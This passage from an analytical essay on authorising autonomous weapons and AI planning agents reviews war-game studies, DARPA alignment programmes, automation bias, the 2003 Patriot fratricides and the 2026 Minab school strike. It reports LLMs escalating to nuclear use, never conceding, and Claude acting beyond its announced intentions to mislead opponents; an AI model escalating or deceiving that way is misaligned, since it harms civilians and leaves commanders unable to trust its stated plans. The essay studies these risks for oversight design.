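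*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

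GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won against another model. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won 6 out of 8. If its six wins had been spread at random across its 12 games against other models, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance of all six falling in deadline games. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

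The brigade's 40 minutes are a deadline too, so a planning agent that looks restrained in exercises without time pressure should also be tested when time is running out.

Payne's results also complicate the idea of building trust gradually. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. It was misleading an opponent, which leaders in a crisis may be expected to do. The games provide no evidence that it would mislead its own commander, but a system's good record on small decisions may still not predict how it will handle large ones.

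The games have other limits as a guide to real use. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The models had no superior to obey, and their briefings included personalities, one of them tolerant of risk. The simulation also sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice because of these replacements.

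The best evidence on consistency comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

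The questions were multiple choice and had no correct answers, so the benchmark can't show which model gives the best advice. The researchers also used a setting that makes a model's answers more random. A headquarters could lower that setting to get the same answer more often, but this wouldn't make the answer better supported.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is closer to the brigade's work because its models chose targets. All of them attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. The average civilian harm they tolerated, on the researchers' casualty measure, rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These were off-the-shelf models in simulated conflicts, and a military version with stricter instructions might do better. The rise over time is the more worrying result because a short exercise would not reveal it.

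The brigade can adapt these designs with little effort. Staff could give their planning agent the clinic case with and without a deadline, in English and in an ally's language, and run each of the four combinations five times. The language matters because Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Twenty runs can't prove that the agent is safe, but if it spares the clinic in only 12 of them, staff will know enough to keep it away from live orders.

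### DARPA's attempts to measure agreement

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has tried to measure whether a system decides as a trusted person would. Its In the Moment programme, announced in March 2022 (DARPA, 2022), deals with decisions that have no single right answer, starting with which casualties to treat first. Turek (2024) says the programme aims to score how well an algorithm matches people whom others trust, where trust means willingness to delegate.

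In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured attributes of 64 military medical staff, such as how far each person favoured patients from their own unit. They then showed each person the decisions of a system set to match them, one set to differ from them and one with no adjustment. People trusted a system more if it decided as they did, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so agreement explained roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between the matched and unadjusted systems, they picked the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

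So the method can produce a system that people would rather delegate to. That doesn't show that they should, because people may like a system that shares their faults. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated. A system that matched a medic's preference for treating their own unit first could score well on agreement while breaking that rule.

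A commander's intent also changes faster than their character. The same commander may want radars destroyed on Monday but only silenced on Tuesday, so a profile of their general preferences wouldn't be enough. The programme's second phase, on cybersecurity, began in April 2025, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors.

DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key facet of a second programme, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* (ASIMOV). Its contractors are building software that generates scenarios of increasing ethical difficulty, which DARPA hopes will lead to a benchmark for future autonomous systems. So far, DARPA has described prototypes and aims but no results that a commander could use.

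### A bounded task or a purpose

One view is that machines should receive only bounded tasks. If a munition is given a defined area, a two-hour window and a type of target, the staff can list most of what might go wrong. They can't do that for an order such as "keep the radars silent", because the ways of achieving it are open-ended. Under American doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so they would be responsible even for methods the system used that they hadn't foreseen.

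*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that commanders can convey their intent to uncrewed systems. It accepts that a machine can't understand a mission as a person does, but holds that a machine can form a working model of the objectives, constraints and intent. On this view, the commander can then become confident enough in the machine to delegate to it within defined bounds. The paper illustrates this with a scenario in which an autonomous ground vehicle receives orders encoded in a form that software can act on. The scenario is only an illustration, so it doesn't establish how often this approach would work.

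The clinic case, where the munition went wrong because it had too little information about the purpose, supports this view, while the war games support the narrower one. Even *Meaningful Human Command* keeps the bounds, so the practical disagreement is over what a system may do with information about the purpose.

A cautious compromise is to let an agent at headquarters cancel strikes that no longer serve the purpose, but never add any. Suppose the brigade plans to attack three transmitting radars and the agent wrongly cancels 1 strike in 20. On average, 0.15 more radars survive, which at the risk given earlier means about 0.08 more deaths among the soldiers. Cancelling the strike on the silent radar beside the clinic saves an average of 0.15 lives (0.2 patients less 0.05 soldiers). The agent is therefore worth having only if cases like the clinic occur in at least about half of all missions,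 or if it wrongly cancels fewer than 1 strike in 20. A brigade that rarely meets such cases might do better to have an officer check each target.

### When the purpose and the rules conflict

At the clinic, the original instruction allowed a strike that wasn't needed to achieve the purpose. That conflict is easy to resolve, because permission to attack doesn't oblige the system to do so.

Acting within intent is harder when the purpose seems to require something the rules forbid. Suppose at 11:10, with the helicopters already in the valley, a radar starts transmitting 500 metres outside the box. In the Prussian tradition, officers were expected to adapt to what they saw, even if that violated earlier directives. But the American manual makes commanders at all levels responsible for keeping their soldiers within the law of war and the rules of engagement, and British doctrine limits force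 to what is necessary and legal. Subordinates may depart from the plan, but they have to request a change to a rule. Self-defence is a separate matter, for which the draft rule leaves the brigade other means.

A rule that hinders the brigade may also serve a purpose at a higher level of command. The division commander might have excluded that strip of ground from the box because a relief convoy is due there, and the brigade may not know about the convoy.

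An AI agent should have a different default from a person when it is unsure whether to act. The American manual advises subordinates who are unsure whether to call their commander or seize a fleeting opportunity to seize it, if they can do so within the commander's intent. Staff who copied that advice into an agent's instructions would be telling it to act when in doubt. The agent should treat the rules as fixed, use the purpose only to choose among permitted actions, and stop and report when no permitted action serves the purpose.

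The commander can find some conflicts before launch. For example, the draft rule allows only one launch at a time, which leaves a 15-minute gap after any dive, but the purpose calls for 40 minutes of silence. The commander could ask the division to let a second munition wait over empty ground outside the box and enter only after a drone crew has reported what the first one hit. That would keep the safeguard and shorten the gap to a few minutes. If the division refuses, the helicopter pilots need orders to turn back if a radar comes on during the gap.

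## Deciding and supervising during hostilities

At 10:30 the munition is on its launcher. The helicopters are due over the valley at 11:00 and the flight to the box takes 15 minutes, so the brigade commander has until 10:45 to decide. That is a long time by the standards of air defence. In 2003, the crew of an American Patriot missile battery had about a minute to decide whether an object on their radar, which turned out to be a British aircraft, was a missile. But even 15 minutes is hardly enough to study a trial report, so the commander has to do most of the thinking earlier.

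### Deciding in advance

*Meaningful Human Command*, by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt, proposes an "advance control directive". The idea comes from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide. Before an operation, with experts at hand, a commander would likewise set out what an autonomous system may and may not do, and accept responsibility for it.

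Devitt considers both fast and slow systems. A cyber defence may react before a person notices anything, while an underwater drone may do so little for weeks that its supervisor stops paying attention. Commanders would rehearse with the system in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones until they could follow each decision. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

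The medical comparison is most useful for thinking about the information a commander receives. A patient's directive has more legal weight if it follows sustained conversations with an expert medical team, and misleading advice can undermine it. Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information chosen to suit someone's agenda did not decide freely enough to be morally responsible. A staff that omits failed trials from its briefing therefore takes over part of the commander's decision.

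Devitt also reports a large body of evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. She answers that a machine, unlike a patient, can have narrow limits and has no wishes that might change. That helps with the box and the two-hour window, but a munition that follows an out-of-date directive is still dangerous, so the directive needs to state what would make it lapse.

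Days before an attack with the munition, the staff can settle its error rates, the conditions it was tested in, the acceptable ratio of harms and the instructions for a lost radio link. On the morning of the attack, they have to check the traffic, the weather, the radars' activity and the software on the launcher. They can find out months ahead what a building is used for, but somebody has to check again before an attack.

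### A two-minute briefing

The briefing can be short if its entries are facts with times attached, and if the commander has agreed beforehand which answers mean no.

| Item | This morning's answer | Refuse if |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the radars silent from 11:00 to 11:40 | The launch would no longer help with that |
| Targets | 4 radars, all transmitting at 10:20 | Fewer than two are working |
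| Civilians | 40 trucks, counted at 10:20 | The count is over 60, or will be more than 30 minutes old at launch |
| Munition | The version with a receiver, running the software from the trials | The versions differ, or nobody has looked |
| Expected accuracy | About 97 strikes in 100 would hit radars, on the cautious figure | The figure is below 90, or nobody can give one |
| Conditions | Daylight, clear air, tested altitude | Any of these is outside the tested range |
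| Blind spots | It can't recognise surrender or see people indoors | Either could matter in this box and nobody has checked |
| Stopping it | The recall order worked in today's radio check; without a link it disarms and comes down on empty ground | The crew can't say what it will do |
| Changes | None since the last authorisation | Something has changed and nobody has assessed it |
| Objections | The intelligence officer thinks one radar is about to leave | Somebody has an objection that nobody can answer |

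A missing answer should count as a refusal. The staff should also bring an alternative, such as artillery with an officer checking each target, because refusing is much harder when the only other choice is to send the helicopters in unprotected.

Any form like this can turn into what Devitt calls a "box ticking ritual". Asking for numbers and times instead of ticks helps a little. During rehearsals, the staff could also occasionally enter something wrong on the form, such as yesterday's truck count, and see whether the commander notices.

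### How people use a machine's advice

The briefing assumes that people will question the system's output. The best-known experiment on this in a military context is by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and published the results in 2024. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. Their reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

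For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person had to identify ten aircraft from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

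The cadets did better than the public. On the easier half of the task, where a careful person could see the right answer, they switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The advice was wrong in only about half the trials. In those trials, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

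Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice, the cadets in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. Those figures probably overstate distrust. The cadets' figure represents 229 rejections in 516 trials, and 516 is about the total one would expect if it included every easier trial with AI advice. The advice would have been right in only about 258 of those, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten pieces of good advice. More likely, many of them had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could explain some of the refusals to switch.

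The result is encouraging, but it comes from students who identified pictures in a 12-minute survey for bonus course points. The study also doesn't cover omissions, where people miss something because the machine raised no alarm, and it can't show that training caused the difference.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made almost no difference. An army wants officers to respond to evidence of testing, but officers who do so depend on that evidence being true. A launch crew told in a briefing that the munition is "fully tested" may well trust it at dusk, even if the tests covered only daylight.

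A good record can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A month of correct strikes might make the staff less likely to catch the first wrong one. Rejecting a correct output can be just as deadly. The American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, according to the same paper.

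### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system, which killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The crew of a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The object met all the criteria, so the crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

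The British inquiry's findings, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), show how much the battery's crew did not know. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen didn't know about it either. The criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than just the ones Iraq had, and were broad enough for a descending Tornado to meet. Because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of what was flying. They also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

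The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, which the crew had obeyed. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

Two days later, according to Bertuccelli (2004), a Patriot radar picked up an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. Nobody was hurt.

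After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* how batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to interference between radars. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Searching with its own seeker, the missile found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

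US Central Command's account differs in places. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports that Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that the command centre then ordered the launch. With each report, the other operators became "increasingly confident". They were using the same kind of radar and software, and they took each other's errors for confirmation. Two munitions running one model present the same problem.

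Central Command decided against disciplinary action. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order, on the grounds that he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army taught them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights over the whole campaign, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, there could have been millions of occasions for a unit to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could get somebody killed. The brigade's box has the same problem on a smaller scale, with trucks in place of aircraft. The board also found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and recommended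 giving operators more control.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had also revealed the misclassifications, but the information never reached the crews' training or procedures. Two of the 11 American engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft. An Army inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

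Patriot is also a real case of suspended authorisation. After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' permission to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision more or less took Patriot out of the war. Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. He still thinks a highly automated mode is necessary against a mass attack because it would overwhelm human operators.

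The standby order was a good idea, but it failed because people in different places expected "ready" to do different things. If the brigade commander suspends the munition, the order should state the munition's physical condition, for example "off the launcher, with the power disconnected".

### AI and targeting in Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began a large air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. On the first day, that averages about one target every 86 seconds.

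Officials have confirmed the general role of AI. Senior US officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that people approved the strikes, according to Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*.

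On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, causing the civilian harm that has attracted most attention. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry, although investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release it until after the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

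All more specific information comes from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed officials. The reports agree that the intelligence was old. The school, which had a website, stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show a wall between them by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. An American analyst noted changes at the site years before the strike, but nobody read the note because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

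Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If they are right, the software worked as its designers intended.

Reports conflict on AI's role in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its sources. By autumn, Bloomberg was reporting that Maven had recommended the site and that officials involved in the unpublished review blamed overreliance on AI, old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), writing in a partisan newsletter, reported this under the headline *Pentagon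 Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which is much stronger than the findings the article cites.

The two sets of reports may be compatible, because a system that copies an old error from a database, rather than making a new one, may still pass it on too quickly for anyone to notice. It remains unknown whether Maven picked the site itself or passed on an existing entry, what the people who approved it saw, and how long they looked. Nobody outside the military can say whether the campaign's AI tools increased or reduced civilian deaths overall, because that would require a count of wrong targets with and without them.

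Time pressure on the day is a poor excuse in this case, because the school had been there for years before the war. If comparing old and new satellite images took ten minutes per target, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts, at any time in the weeks before. Doubtful sites would have taken longer, but the wall and the school's separate entrance were visible from above. Commanders who receive a list of fixed targets should ask when somebody last looked at each one. They should also have the software block entries whose last check is too old, since users under pressure will click past a warning.

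### When to suspend

An authorisation should expire by default. The draft rule for the munition ends at noon, so it lapses even if the staff forget it. Some changes should end an authorisation before its set expiry.

| Change | What the brigade does at once | What it needs before starting again |
|---|---|---|
| A software update | Takes updated munitions off the launchers | New trial figures and a lawyer's view on whether to repeat the legal review |
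| New enemy tactics, such as dummy radars or transmitters on trucks | Stops launches wherever the enemy might use them | Trials against the new tactic |
| More civilians in the box | Stops launches and recalls any munition in the air | A fresh count within the limit |
| An unexpected error | Stops launches of that version everywhere | An explanation, and evidence that the remedy works |
| No reports of what the strikes hit | Stops until somebody can look | A drone or patrol that can reach the wrecks |

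Stopping should be easier than restarting, because killing a driver by restarting too soon is worse than delaying the brigade with a needless stop. Any member of the launch crew should be able to stop a launch, but only the division commander should be able to lift a suspension.

### Two trucks among six strikes

Suppose three brigades use the munition under the same rule for a week, with about 40 trucks and four radars in each box. They make six strikes, and drone crews report six radars destroyed. A few days later, patrols reach the wrecks and find four radars and two farm trucks.

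On the cautious figure, about 2.9 per cent of strikes should have been wrong. If the strikes were independent, the chance of no mistakes in six is 0.971^6, or 0.838. The chance of exactly one is 6 × 0.029 × 0.971^5, or 0.150. That leaves

1 − 0.838 − 0.150 = 0.012

or about 1.2 per cent, for two or more. Either the brigades were very unlucky, or the munition is less reliable here than it was in its trials. Its use should stop.

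A single mistake would have been much weaker evidence, since at least one would occur in about 16 per cent of such weeks. The draft rule still stops launches after one mistake, because pausing to find out what happened does little harm. Two mistakes in six justify withdrawing the munition until somebody has explained them.

The staff should check the conditions of each strike before relying on the 1.2 per cent figure. If all six strikes were made in the worst conditions the division commander may allow, with 75 trucks and two radars, the expected error rate would be 10 per cent and the chance of two or more mistakes about 11 per cent. Two or more mistakes would then be statistically unremarkable, but still a good reason to reconsider the limits.

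The reason to continue is that surviving radars can shoot down helicopters. If each surviving radar causes 0.5 deaths on average, as assumed earlier, a munition that picks the right target two times in three saves about 0.33 soldiers per strike. It also kills about 0.33 drivers. Continuing therefore has no net benefit even if every life counts equally, and artillery with an officer checking each target would probably do better.

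A serious problem can also go unnoticed when there are few strikes. If the true error rate had risen to 20 per cent, six strikes would produce two or more mistakes only 34 per cent of the time. A week without errors is therefore weak evidence that the munition still works as it did in the trials, and the other triggers in the table matter more than the error count.

### Why the first reports missed them

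The drone crews were looking for destroyed radars, and from 1,000 metres up a burnt truck with a tall metal frame looks much like a destroyed radar. Both trucks had been passing close to a transmitting radar, and the munition had attributed the radar's signal to them. When the trucks exploded, the radar crews nearby switched off. The brigades' listening posts heard the signals stop and took this as confirmation that the radars had been destroyed.

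Damage assessors mostly check whether a strike destroyed its target, and they often take for granted that the target was what the attacker thought it was. An assessor of the strike at Minab who had the old database entry and a picture of a ruined building could have recorded a success. Assessors may also use the same video and have the same assumptions as the people who approved the strike.

American records suggest how much this can miss. The New York Times obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East since 2014, and found deeply flawed intelligence and thousands of civilian deaths. In one case, a review established that an "object" on the video had been a child. Those assessments began because someone had reported casualties. If a strike kills a driver on an empty road and nobody reports it, there may be no review.

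The trigger is also less likely to be reached if assessors miss mistakes. If they recognise only half of the wrongful strikes, a munition with a true error rate of 20 per cent will appear to have one of 10 per cent, and the chance of seeing two or more mistakes in six strikes falls from 34 to 11 per cent. The brigade could catch more mistakes by giving pictures of the wreck to analysts who don't know what the munition reported, and asking them to identify it. It should do this for strikes that look doubtful and for a random sample of apparent successes. The staff can also listen for the radar's signal for several days after a strike, since a radar that its crew has only switched off will probably come back on.

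### Starting again

The explanation for the two trucks is invented, but testers can easily miss this kind of problem in a trial. The testers in the example had parked their vehicles far apart, so nobody had found out whether the receiver could tell which of two neighbouring vehicles was transmitting.

Restoring the old authorisation would require new trials with trucks driving past working radars. To show again, with 95 per cent confidence, that the munition misidentifies no more than 0.24 per cent of trucks, testers would need about 1,250 of these trials without an error, which could take weeks.

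The division commander could allow a narrower use sooner, in boxes with no civilian vehicles, for one day at a time. The next briefing should list the two trucks under "Changes", because the crew taking over may not know about them.
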